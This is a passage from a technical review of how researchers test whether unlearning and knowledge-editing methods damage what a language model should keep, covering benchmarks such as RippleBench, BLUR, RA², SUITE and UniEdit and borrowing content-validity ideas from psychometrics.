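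Retraining without a document is a sensible standard when someone has a right to withdraw that document. It makes less sense for a dangerous capability, because a developer who wants a model to forget how to make a pathogen wants that knowledge gone even if other documents contain it.

### Sorting facts with a knowledge graph

In DUSK, the researchers knew which facts were shared because they had invented them. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, a tool for finding shared facts in real documents. LUCID extracts facts from the forget documents and the retained documents and turns each collection into a *knowledge graph*, in which a fact is a link between two things, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts". It then deletes from the forget graph every fact that has an exact match in the retain graph, and a language model writes questions about the remaining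 facts.

LUCID tests forgetting, so it discards facts that appear in both the forget and retain data. For a collection of news articles, this removed about a third of the forget graph, cutting it from 24,763 facts to 16,912. Four unlearned models then gave 71 to 73 percent fewer answers that looked like failures to forget, as judged by wording, but much of that drop came from having 45 percent fewer questions. The 7,851 discarded facts would be a good source of questions for a preservation test, because their answers should stay the same after unlearning.

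A graph can also put facts on the wrong side of the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. In a manual check, 76 percent of the facts extracted from news articles were accurate, as were 61 percent of those from books. Exact matching misses a shared fact if the documents use different names for the same person, such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. The test would then treat a fact that the model should keep as one that it should forget. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that two identical entries can mean different things in context. Peleg and colleagues, who checked the boundary in SUITE by hand, warn that a model-built graph can misplace facts in both directions.

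A document that a developer wants a model to forget may also contain facts the model should keep. Xiong, Pepe and Chang, in *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, give the example of a text that mentions that Paris is the capital of France. They tried replacing the full text in the forget set with a list of extracted facts. With gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, this reduced the loss on retained material from 54 to 19 percent, but it also reduced forgetting from 83 to 55 percent.

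### Questions that mix target and harmless content

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) found that popular unlearning benchmarks use target questions and harmless questions that are unrealistically different from each other, which makes unlearning methods look better than they are. For example, the target questions might be about bioweapons while the harmless ones come from a general exam. Their benchmark, BLUR, puts both kinds of question into one prompt. One prompt asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from a different series of novels.

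The researchers measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remained after unlearning. With gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.31 when they asked the harmless question alone and 0.14 when they joined it to a target question. When the target was knowledge about famous people, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.09. They did not report the same scores for the original model on the joined questions. The original model may also answer each question more briefly when it gets two at once, so unlearning might not explain the whole difference.

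In another test, wrong options in a general multiple-choice exam were replaced with terms from the topic targeted for removal, such as the name of a viral enzyme in an algebra question. Accuracy under RMU fell from 61 to 50 percent, while under four other methods it changed by less than two points. The right answer to the algebra question hasn't changed, so the loss is clearly a side effect.

The joined questions are also fairly easy to judge if the tester scores each half separately. BLUR avoids the harder cases by choosing harmless halves that are far from the target. For the famous people, the researchers had a language model suggest unrelated subjects, because they could not be sure that more closely related knowledge should be kept.

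Hu and colleagues do give one harder example: whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a weapon, and they say it is unclear how a model should respond after unlearning bioweapons. This question seems easier than they suggest, since a doctor needs the answer and it would hardly help an attacker. Questions about what makes the toxin break down are harder, because the same answer could help a food safety inspector destroy it and an attacker keep it intact. The inspector and a biosecurity specialist could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model should answer.

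### Three labels

Testers can handle such disagreement by giving every item one of three labels. *Must change* means that a correct removal or edit has to alter the answer. *Must stay* means that losing the answer is a side effect. *Disputed* means that informed people who accept the purpose of the removal still disagree about the item, or that the decision depends on something nobody can find out, such as the contents of the training data. The tester reports disputed items separately. At least two people should label the items independently before anyone sees the altered model's answers, because afterward they may be tempted to decide that a lost answer was part of the target.

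An edit might make London the capital of France, which is the kind of false fact that RippleEdits uses. The model's answer about the capital of France must then change, while its answer about the population of Poland must stay the same. But the edit doesn't determine which country London is in, because either London is now in France or France has its capital abroad. Labeling that question uncertain works well because the tester doesn't have to invent an answer. Most edits that developers need will correct a real mistake, and then the tester can look up many of the consequences. For example, whether Messi's country of residence changed along with his team is uncertain from the edit alone, but the tester can check a newspaper.

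The hospital's model is a harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its developer removes knowledge of biological weapons and writes 300 questions about toxins and infections. The judges agree that 40 answers must change and 200 must stay, but disagree about the other 60. After the removal, the model has lost 10 of the 200 answers that must stay and 36 of the 60 disputed ones. Leaving out the disputed answers gives a loss of 5 percent. Counting them all as answers that must stay gives 46 out of 260, or 17.7 percent. Counting only the 36 lost ones that way gives 46 out of 236, or 19.5 percent. Reporting 5 percent for the answers that must stay and 60 percent for the disputed ones is more useful to the hospital than any single figure, because its doctors can read the 36 questions and decide whether they need the answers.

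The labels still depend on who the judges are, and a panel of doctors would probably mark fewer items as disputed than a mixed panel. A developer could also hide damage by calling awkward items disputed. Publishing the disputed items and their share of the total, here 20 percent, would make this easier to notice. The labels also need an adjustment for the Weasley case, where the model should lose one fact and keep the other. The tester can treat the two facts as a single item, which the model passes if it still knows exactly one of the two fathers.

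### When the target is a habit

The boundary of a habit, such as flattering users, is harder to draw because no list of facts or documents defines the habit. "This is an excellent essay" is flattery if the essay is poor but a fair assessment if it is good. The tester therefore has to know the essay's quality before labeling a request for feedback, and needs to make the same request with weak and strong essays.

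Suppose a model praises 80 percent of weak essays and 95 percent of strong ones before the removal, and 20 and 60 percent after it. The drop on weak essays is intended, but the 35-point drop on strong essays is a side effect. If a test with equal numbers of each measured only the overall rate of praise, it would show a fall from 87.5 to 40 percent, and an evaluator might count all of it as success.

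People will disagree about middling essays, and praise comes in degrees. A teacher may want the model to find something kind to say about a ten-year-old's weak story, while an editor may want only the faults. People are therefore likely to dispute a larger share of items than they would for a fact. The tester could instead ask several judges how much praise each essay deserves, and measure whether the removal brought the model closer to their ratings or made it harsher than they thought the essays deserved.

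## Which kinds of neighbors are damaged

A tester can't check every answer that must stay the same, and will want to ask most questions where damage is likely. The obvious candidates are neighbors of the target, and a question can be near the target in several ways. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of the novelist J. K. Rowling. A question about an actor in the Harry Potter films is close to the target in meaning. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is close in form if the forget set asks when Rowling was born. Even an algebra question is close if it follows a mention of Rowling in the same message.

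Researchers have mostly studied one kind of closeness at a time, with different models, methods and scores. Their results are better evidence that a given kind matters than of how much it matters compared with the others.

### Closeness in meaning

The largest test of closeness in meaning is RippleBench-Bio, from *RippleBench*. It starts from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, which researchers often use to check whether a model has forgotten such knowledge. A language model reduces each question to a topic, so a question about how anthrax toxin is made becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. A search program then ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to the topic and returns the top 1,000. An article's distance from the topic is its place in this ranking. One language model extracts facts from each article, and another turns them into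 five multiple-choice questions. RippleBench-Bio uses every fifth article in the rankings, which gives 70,706 topics and 352,961 questions.

The researchers define the *ripple effect* as a function of distance. Let U(c) be a model's accuracy on the questions about topic c. The ripple effect at distance x is

R(x) = average of [U(c) for the original model − U(c) for the altered model]

over all topics c at that distance. This is the same before-and-after loss that goes into a domain score, averaged separately at each distance.

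One study tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each altered by a different unlearning method. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance from the target. All eight altered versions did markedly worse at distance 1, where gradient difference and a method called TAR cut accuracy by more than 25 percent of its original level. Accuracy generally recovered farther out, but even past rank 50 it remained below the original model's. With gradient difference and TAR, losses were large at all distances. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage at ranks 50 and 500.

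The damage also depended on when training stopped. Accuracy fell steadily over eight saved stages of RMU, but with gradient difference it fell sharply and then recovered. A developer who tests one stage and releases a later one can't assume that the test result still applies.

The curves are harder to interpret than they look, because articles at the same rank can be closely related to one topic and only loosely related to another. Wikipedia has many articles on influenza and related subjects, so the 400th on the list may still be closely related to it. For the Hadza people of Tanzania, the 50th may already be only loosely related. Each point on the curve averages both kinds of topic.

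Words with several senses cause another problem. Agent Orange is a herbicide that the US military used, but the nearest article to it in the ranking is about an album of the same name, and the sixth is about blood oranges. Other matches are stranger. The nearest articles to "aerosol science" included a list of academic databases and an article on the Vaghela dynasty. The researchers checked by hand and found such unexpected matches in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

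A more serious difficulty is that the removal had hundreds of targets, and one article can appear in the rankings for many of them. The mumps virus is sixth in the ranking for a topic about how viruses shut down their host cells. It might also be 700th in the ranking for a bacterial toxin. The researchers count such an article at both distances, so damage to a close neighbor of one target also appears as damage far from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that close neighbors lose 20 points and truly remote topics lose 2, and that 30 percent of the articles at rank 700 are close to some other target. The curve at rank 700 would then show

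0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 points

although the loss on remote topics is only 2. The researchers mention the alternative of giving each article its smallest distance from any target, but chose to count every appearance for simplicity. The smallest distance would suit a preservation set better, because the tester wants to know whether a topic is near anything the developer removed.

They also found that accuracy was much higher on questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics than on the WMDP-Bio questions. They conclude that the methods often suppress answers to particular questions and leave the underlying knowledge in place. This is plausible, but the two sets of questions have different authors and may differ in difficulty. Much of Wikipedia's material on anthrax is also harmless, and a hospital would want the model to keep it.

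### Closeness in form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, suggested that researchers had been checking the wrong neighbors. They used a forget set of 150 questions and answers to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested the model on three other sets of questions. The first had 150 questions about other people in the same professions, such as Mark Twain when the target was Rowling. The second had 182 questions about people closely connected to a target, such as an actor in the films of Rowling's books. The third had 212 questions with the same sentence forms as the forget set, but about none of these people.

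To measure form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer question)

They treated questions as similar in form at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. The similarity score measures spelling more than grammar. Turning "When was {X} born?" into "When was {X} founded?" takes five edits in 21 characters, which gives 0.76, so the two count as similar. "In what year was {X} born?" asks for the same fact as the first question but scores only about 0.6 against it.

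Chang and Lee adjusted each method to reach a similar level of forgetting and kept only questions the original model had answered correctly. Their score averages four measures of answer quality. The table gives the percentage of that score lost after removal, calculated from the scores they report. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. None of these runs used a retain set, which probably helps explain why the losses are so large.

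| Method | Same profession | Connected people | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.9 | 42.3 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 73.9 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 70.0 | 76.0 | 82.5 |

Questions with the same form lost the most under every method, 3.5 to 9.1 points more than the worse-affected of the other two sets. Those two sets, connected people and people in the same profession, lost about the same amount under three of the four methods, so choosing between them made little difference, although earlier researchers had treated that choice as important.

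The finding is less secure than this table suggests. Chang and Lee repeated the experiment on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and write that same-form questions again lost more. The scores in their appendix don't support this. Under gradient ascent, same-profession questions lost 41.9 percent and same-form questions 35.2 percent. Same-profession questions also lost more under DPO (54.9 and 41.8 percent) and under training to answer "I don't know" (70.5 and 64.2 percent), while NPO showed practically no difference. Each set had only 34 questions, so these scores aren't strong evidence either way, but they don't confirm the first result.

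It is also unclear whether sentence form caused the damage. Chang and Lee had a language model reword the questions, and under gradient ascent those from the same-form set still lost more of their score than the others, 55.8 percent against 49.3 percent. They take this as evidence that the effect of form is robust. But if the loss persists after rewording, the wording of the test question can't be the whole cause. A reworded question about Mandela's birth still asks for a date of birth, and the model may have become worse at giving dates of birth. The two sets also had nearly identical scores after removal, 0.310 and 0.313. The same-form questions lost more only because they started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617.

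Another of their experiments is more favorable to the idea. They filled the same sentence forms with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Under gradient ascent, these questions lost 79 to 84 percent, compared with 51 percent for questions about people, even though all the targets were people. If damage depended only on closeness in meaning, we would expect the questions about people to lose more. But the reported scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three decimal places in all four categories, which looks like a copying error, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

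### What a retain set protects

Training on one kind of question should protect whatever the model handles in a similar way, so the choice of retain set provides indirect evidence about closeness. Chang and Lee tried each of their three kinds of neighbor as the retain set and tested the model on all three. The table shows the average percentage of the score lost across the four methods when they added an ordinary training term for the retain set. The first row averages the losses in the previous table.

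| Retain set | Tested on same profession | Tested on connected people | Tested on same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 |
| Same profession | 55.1 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Connected people | 50.2 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| Same form | 53.7 | 53.7 | 46.8 |

Only the same-form retain set gave same-form questions much protection. It also protected the other two kinds somewhat, though less than the set about connected people did. When Chang and Lee instead penalized departures from the original model's predictions, the same-form set gave the best result on all three tests. Same-form questions therefore seem to behave differently from the rest, even if the explanation is uncertain, and a tester who asks only about people in the same profession could miss a sizable loss.

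Bushipaka and colleagues also compared retain sets when removing knowledge of 20 little-known people from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One set held *direct* neighbors, which are things connected to the person. For the historian Benedetto Varchi, who was born in Florence, these include other facts about Florence. Another set held *indirect* neighbors, who are people in the same profession, and a third combined the two. They scored every model on the same mixed test of 738 questions. The original model scored 0.73. With gradient difference, the score fell to 0.34 after training on direct neighbors, 0.65 on indirect neighbors and 0.55 on both. With NPO, the scores were 0.69, 0.78 and 0.74, in the same order.

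They conclude that a retain set should include diverse neighbors, but in these two comparisons the combined set did worse on the mixed test than indirect neighbors alone. It did better only with DPO, by 0.02. The number of questions may matter more here than the kind of neighbor, since there were 1,144 questions about indirect neighbors and only 364 about direct ones. The test also mixes different kinds of neighbor into one score, so it can't show which kind the removal damaged.

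The study adds little evidence on sentence form. Bushipaka and colleagues discuss form as a distinct kind of closeness but could not build a separate set for it from their existing data. Instead, they wrote their new questions in a similar style. These questions averaged 40 percent similarity to the forget set, low enough that Chang and Lee would have classed them as different in form. The general exam doesn't help either, because the model scored only 12.42 percent on it before unlearning, which left little room for the score to fall.

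### Harmless questions in a sensitive context

The experiments described so far presented each question on its own. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept the question and its answer the same but changed the rest of the prompt. *Forget-adjacent utility* is the paper's term for how well a model answers harmless questions when the prompt also contains something related to the target. In the main experiments, the target was hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, and the harmless questions came from MMLU.

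They changed the context in three ways. The mildest change puts a short label, either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk", above a question that might be about accounting. Another replaces one of the wrong options with a term from the target, much as in the test by Hu and colleagues. For example, a question about what a keloid is (a mass of scar tissue) might offer SARS-CoV-2 as an answer. The strongest change puts a complete WMDP question and its answer before an ordinary MMLU question, and only the answer to the MMLU question counts.

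In one comparison, a model altered with RMU scored 56.4 percent on plain MMLU questions but 29.4 percent when a hazardous question came first. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The table shows averages over ten runs with Zephyr-7B-β. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with additional adversarial training, and RA² is the method that Ling and colleagues propose.

| Model | Plain MMLU | "Biosecurity risk" label | Wrong option from the target | Hazardous question first |
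|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Gradient difference | 50.8 | 41.1 | 47.3 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 42.3 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

The original model's score varies between the tests, so the fairest comparison is with the top row of each column. Putting a hazardous question first lowered the original model's score by 2.2 points and the RMU model's by 27, from 56.5 to 29.5 percent. If the RMU model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know an answer, it knows 42 percent of the answers without the hazardous question and 6 percent with it. RMU-LAT looks like the best of the four altered models on plain MMLU, but it does no better than guessing after a hazardous question.

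The effect was smaller on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After RMU, the model scored 57.3 percent on plain MMLU questions and 44.5 percent when they followed a hazardous question, while the original model scored about 73 percent in both cases. RMU lowered the plain MMLU score more on this model, so a standard MMLU test would have given some warning.

The damage to the altered models went beyond the caution that some developers might welcome after a hazardous question. Ling and colleagues asked what pigment makes plants green, after a note saying that the prompt was part of a biosecurity review and that no operational instructions were needed. The RMU model answered "chlorophyll" without the note but produced "This is a saaaa" with it. A hospital could easily run into this problem if a doctor pasted in a page of guidance on anthrax and then asked an unrelated question about a patient's blood pressure.

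The strongest test lacks a useful control, a harmless question in place of the hazardous one. Without it, some of the loss could come from putting any text before the question, even though the original model still performed well. The labels do allow this kind of comparison. Ling and colleagues measured how far each altered model's preferences among the four options had moved from the original's. RMU's moved more under the label "biosecurity risk" than under "general biology", so the subject of the context makes a difference.

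Text resembling the forget set probably sets off RMU's push in a random direction before the model reaches the harmless question. RA² instead pushes the activations for such text toward ones that the model produces on ordinary text. When Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of this push, accuracy barely changed on WMDP-Bio, which tests forgetting (29.5 percent against 29.3), or on MMLU, which tests general knowledge (57.1 against 56.6). After a hazardous question, however, the reversed version scored 24.0 percent and the normal one 43.0, a difference that did not show up on the other two tests.

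### Closeness inside the model

Meaning, form and context are all categories that people impose from outside. The model's activations might show more directly which questions it treats as similar. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, took the activations for each retained example before unlearning and measured their distance from those for the forget set:

d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

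Here h is the list of activations for the example, μ is the average over the forget set, and Σ measures how much the forget set's activations vary and move together. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the forget-set examples vary little. Retained examples closer to the forget set were damaged more. This fits the formula for a single edit, in which the shift in an untargeted text grows with its overlap with the edited text.

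Xu and colleagues then used the distance to choose which retained examples to train on more often. An example's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank / N)

where rank is its place in order of closeness and N is the number of nearby examples that get extra weight. With invented settings of β = 2 and N = 200, the 100th closest example has a weight of 2 and is twice as likely to appear as a distant one. The change raised the average score on neighboring questions from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed about the same. The original model had scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained.

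A tester can calculate these distances before the removal. When Xu and colleagues checked part of their data, they found that 95 percent of the distances changed by less than 2.8 percent during training and that their order hardly changed. But the tester needs access to the model's activations, which a company that only rents a model may not have. The measure of damage is also rough, because it compares the wording of the new output with the original model's and so counts a correct answer in different words as partly lost.

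The best recent evidence on knowledge editing comes from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applied five editing methods to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using edits from RippleEdits. On average, the edits broke 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same, close to what Cohen and colleagues found with GPT-2.

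AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave the edited layer's output unchanged for a stored collection of texts, had the highest rate, 71.2 percent. This protection evidently does little for facts near the edit that the collection leaves out. AlphaEdit would probably score much better on a locality test that drew its questions from the same background texts.

Huang and colleagues also looked at which facts were lost. Losses were more frequent when the preserved facts were close to the edited fact inside the model and, most clearly, when the preserved facts were densely packed together. The researchers point out that these are correlations. Their analysis sorts edits by closeness in the edited layer, so it does not separate facts that share a subject with the edit from facts that share a relation (such as other footballers' teams after an edit to Messi's), a distinction that matters to someone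 writing questions.

They do provide a mathematical reason to expect trouble from very close facts. Suppose that an edit must leave one preserved fact exactly as it was, and that the change to the weights can't exceed a size B. The edit can then move the output for its own fact by at most

B · ‖k‖ · √(1 − d²)

where ‖k‖ is the magnitude of the list of numbers representing the edited fact, and d is the cosine similarity between that list and the one for the preserved fact. The cosine is 0 if the two have no overlap and 1 if they point the same way. At 0.6, the edit can move the output 80 percent as far as it could with no overlap. At 0.95 it can manage only 31 percent. If the edit needs a larger movement than that, it must either fail or disturb the preserved fact. A single very close fact is enough to cause this conflict, and a set of questions with a typical distance from the edit might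 not include it.

### When the developer removes a habit

All of these studies removed facts or knowledge of a subject, so they provide no direct evidence about the side effects of removing a habit, such as flattering users. The same kinds of closeness may not apply, because a habit affects answers on every subject. Removing flattery may be most likely to affect related habits, such as encouraging a beginner or agreeing with a user who is right.

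Some results show that unlearning facts can change a model's general behavior. Chang and Lee trained a model to answer "I don't know" to 150 questions about ten people, and its score on questions about other people fell by more than 70 percent. Part of this drop may be lost knowledge, but the simplest explanation is that the model learned to say "I don't know" much more widely than intended. If a habit added for a narrow purpose can spread this far, the effects of removing a habit could plausibly spread too.

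In an example from Ling and colleagues, Zephyr could still choose among options after gradient difference but could no longer write a usable answer. It scored 50.8 percent on MMLU, 7.3 points below the original, while its score on a test of truthfulness in free-form answers fell from 34.8 to 0.0. On MMLU questions with altered options, it chose the right letter 47.3 percent of the time, but its written answers had no words in common with the correct ones.

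### Which strata the evidence supports

Facts about the target's own subject should be in a separate stratum from facts about similar subjects, because damage to one group doesn't always extend to the other. The curves in *RippleBench* mostly recover gradually with distance, whereas in the Challenger experiment JensUn erased everything the model knew about the shuttle and left the Columbia group unharmed. These results are compatible, because an average over thousands of topics can change gradually even if the model loses some topics entirely and keeps others intact. A tester who combined the two groups of shuttle questions would see a moderate loss and might conclude that the model had become slightly worse at all of them. The high rate of broken facts after edits is another reason to test the subject itself thoroughly.

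Similar subjects need at least one more stratum, and the tester should sort topics by how close they are to the nearest target. People who know the field will sort them better than a search ranking, at least for the few hundred topics a preservation set can cover. Distant subjects should also keep a stratum, because gradient difference and TAR caused damage at every distance in *RippleBench*.

The case for a stratum of questions that share the target questions' form is weaker, because the evidence comes mainly from one experiment on ten people, and the same researchers' second experiment suggests the opposite. The stratum is still worth including, since a loss there would be easy to miss and the questions take little effort to write. To find out what causes a loss, the tester can write two kinds of question about unrelated people. If Rowling was removed, "When was Mandela born?" would have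 the same form as a target question, while "How old was Mandela in 1990?" would depend on the same kind of fact in different words. If the model gets worse only at the first kind, form is the likelier cause. Words from the forget set used in another sense, like the "Challenger" in Challenger Deep, need separate questions.

Context works better as a condition than as a stratum, because any question can appear with or without sensitive text around it. The tester can take some questions from every stratum and ask each one three times, once alone, once after a harmless passage and once after a passage related to the target. The harmless passage is the control that the strongest test by Ling and colleagues lacked. The tester can also treat answer format as a condition, by asking some questions both as multiple choice and as requests for a written reply.

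Distance from the forget set in activation space is more useful for finding questions than for reporting results. A hospital can act on learning that its model has become worse at infection control, but not on learning that it has become worse at the tenth of questions nearest to the forget set. Within the infection-control stratum, though, the tester could use distance to find the questions most at risk. If the tester then asks more of those questions, they have to correct for this when averaging over the stratum, or the average will overstate the loss.

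These results don't rank neighbors consistently from most to least vulnerable, and the unlearning method may matter as much as the kind of closeness. After RMU, Zephyr answered plain MMLU questions almost as well as before but failed when hazardous text preceded them. Gradient ascent reduced plain MMLU accuracy from 58.1 to 27.0 percent, which is close to guessing. A developer who switches methods should test all the strata again, including those the previous method left undamaged.

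## What current benchmarks test and leave out

Most developers use a published benchmark rather than writing a preservation set from scratch, so they can find only the kinds of damage its questions test for. Psychometricians call the fit between a test's items and its domain *content validity*, and they have ways of judging it before anyone takes the test.

### The parts of content validity

The textbook chapter *Content validity* uses Haynes, Richard and Kubany's 1995 definition, under which the elements of a test should be "relevant to and representative of the targeted construct". The construct is whatever the tester wants to measure, which for a preservation test is the model's untargeted behavior. Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983) found that test specialists had used the term for several different ideas, three of which apply directly here. *Domain clarity* means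 that the domain's definition makes clear which items belong. *Content relevance* means that the domain covers what the test's user wants to know about. *Content representativeness* means that the items adequately sample the domain.

A test can contain only relevant items and still cover its domain badly. Fitzpatrick gives the example of an algebra test that represents textbook problems on linear algebra and logarithms well but contains no trigonometry. Its total score is therefore weak evidence of a pupil's skill in elementary algebra as a whole.

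For domain clarity, Fitzpatrick recommends a 1978 list by the test specialist James Popham. A domain definition should include rules for the content and structure of the items, scoring rules, the instructions to the test taker and at least one sample item. A definition for knowledge of the shuttle Challenger outside the disaster might allow any question about the shuttle's design, crews or earlier missions that has a single answer of at most four words.

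Fitzpatrick wanted to abandon the term "content validity". She argued that validity concerns what a score means, whereas people judge content by looking at the questions, without seeing any answers. Her objection matters even to someone who keeps the term, because sound questions can still produce a misleading score. For example, judges might approve a hundred questions on immunology, and the altered model might then do badly because it no longer follows the instruction to reply with a single letter. The low score would not show that the model had lost knowledge of immunology.

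### Blueprints and expert ratings

A *blueprint* is a table that sets how many test items each part of the domain gets. *Content validity* gives an example for a 150-item test of early literacy, with 40 items on letters and their sounds, 40 on rhyming, alliteration and blending sounds, and 70 on spoken vocabulary and sentences. Experts then judge whether the blueprint captures the domain and whether the items fit the blueprint.

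The proportions can come from a survey. An organization that certifies radiographers asks working radiographers how often they perform each procedure, and its test covers the procedures that a high percentage of them perform. A hospital could ask its staff how often they use a model for each task and set the proportions to match.

A blueprint also makes omissions easier to see. If a questionnaire about panic attacks leaves out nausea, the remaining symptoms, such as fear of dying, count for too much in the total. Similarly, if a preservation set has no questions on the target's own subject, the score will reflect only other subjects.

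Experts can also rate the items one at a time. The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a measure for this in 1975, the *content validity ratio*. Each judge decides whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If N judges rate the item and nₑ of them call it essential, the ratio is

(nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every judge calls an item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If 9 out of 10 judges call it essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. Small panels can agree by luck. If each judge chose between "essential" and "not essential" by tossing a coin, a panel of three would unanimously choose "essential" 12.5 percent of the time, while at least 9 out of 10 judges would choose it about 1 percent of the time.

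The ratio covers only items that someone has written. Thirty questions about shuttle launch dates could each score a perfect 1.0 even if the set had nothing on how the shuttle worked. The ratio also doesn't detect near-duplicates, because ten versions of one good question would all score well.

A tester can look for missing topics by asking the judges to list what the test should cover before they see any questions. For example, if they name 40 topics and the test has questions on 26 of them, it covers 65 percent of the list. The judges will forget some topics too, but probably not all the same ones as the test's author.

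### Eight preservation sets

The table applies these ideas to eight widely used or recent preservation sets. The unlearning targets are fictional authors in TOFU (Maini et al., 2024), news articles or the Harry Potter books in MUSE (Shi et al., 2024), and 200 famous people in RWKU (Jin et al., 2024). WMDP (Li et al., 2024) tests whether hazardous knowledge is gone, and researchers usually pair it with MMLU to check what survived. The Challenger results come from the SUITE benchmark.

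The other three benchmarks test editing. Researchers adapted zsRE from a 2017 reading-comprehension dataset by Levy and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues built CounterFact in 2022. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the UniEdit benchmark to cover a much wider range of subjects than earlier editing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What should survive | Source of the items | Kinds of neighbor | Number of items | Overlap with the retain set |
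|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Knowledge of other authors and of the world | Mostly written by a language model | Other invented authors, real authors, distant facts | Up to 3,960 on invented authors, 100 on real authors, 117 on the world | Complete for invented authors, none for the rest |
| MUSE | Knowledge from the retained documents | News articles, or a Harry Potter fan wiki | Other news, or the same novels | 100 for each collection | Questions and training text come from the same collection |
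| WMDP with MMLU | General academic knowledge | Existing exams and study materials | Mostly distant subjects, with a few close ones | 14,042 in 57 subjects | None with the usual retain set, which is Wikipedia text |
| RWKU | Knowledge related to the person, and general ability | Written by a language model, plus existing exams | People and things connected to the target, distant subjects | 11,379 on neighbors, plus the exams | The benchmark supplies no retain set |
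| CounterFact | Facts about similar subjects | Wikidata | Same relation and same original answer | About 10 per edit | The benchmark supplies no retain set |
| zsRE | Unrelated facts | Questions people typed into Google | Distant facts | 1 per edit | The benchmark supplies no retain set |
| UniEdit | Facts in 25 domains | Wikidata, reworded by a language model | Shared subject, relation or object, and random facts | About 311,000, 1 per edit | The benchmark supplies no retain set |
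| SUITE | Everything except the target facts | Written by a language model, then checked by people | The target's own subject, 15 other subjects, same form, same words, general knowledge | About 650 per target | No shared questions, but many shared subjects |

The two older editing benchmarks, CounterFact and zsRE, don't test the facts most at risk from an edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, CounterFact checks whether the model still places other Paris landmarks in Paris, but not whether it still knows how tall the tower is. Tests with RippleEdits found heavy losses among such facts about the edited subject. The zsRE question might be about something unrelated, such as a film, so a wrong answer would indicate very general damage.

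The Harry Potter version of MUSE doesn't clearly separate what to forget from what to keep, because its retained collection is a fan wiki about the same novels the model is meant to forget. A single fact can therefore appear on both sides. Keeping that fact can be correct if the target is the text of the books, but a tester who wants the model to lose the story as well would need different questions. RWKU includes close neighbors, but Peleg and colleagues point out that it doesn't control how close they are, so its average mixes near and distant ones in unknown proportions.

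SUITE covers the most kinds of neighbor. Its stated domain, everything else the model knows, is also by far the broadest, and no set of 650 questions can represent it. Most of the eight benchmarks test little besides short factual answers, though RWKU adds tests of reasoning, and Peleg and colleagues also check written replies to general requests. None of the eight puts harmless questions after sensitive text as a standard condition, though BLUR combines the two in one prompt. DUSK focuses on overlapping documents, and RippleBench measures how loss varies with distance. None of the eight weights its questions by how often people would ask them.

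### How UniEdit draws its questions

Of the eight benchmarks, UniEdit comes closest to a random draw from a list. Chen and colleagues started from the 113.7 million entities in Wikidata, which include people, places, objects and ideas. They removed entities without an English label and those whose descriptions suggested little useful content, leaving 29.9 million. They also reduced the types of relation from 12,300 to about 2,400 by dropping those that point to things like images and web addresses.

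They then assigned entities to 25 domains, such as biology, political science and civil engineering. GPT-4 wrote keywords for each domain, and a search engine retrieved entities with matching labels or descriptions. Keeping only exact matches removed mistakes such as an entity that matched only "black" in a search for "black hole".

A program draws 30,000 entities from each domain, one at a time. Before each draw, every entity e that is still available has the weight

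w(e) = f(e) / γ^ψ(e,S)

Here f(e) is a starting weight based on how relevant the entity is to the domain, S is the set of entities already drawn, and ψ measures how similar e is to that set. The constant γ controls how much similarity lowers the weight. An entity's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If γ were 2, for example, an entity would keep its full starting weight when ψ is 0 and an eighth of it when ψ is 3. So after many comets have been drawn, another comet is less likely to be drawn than a telescope with the same starting weight.

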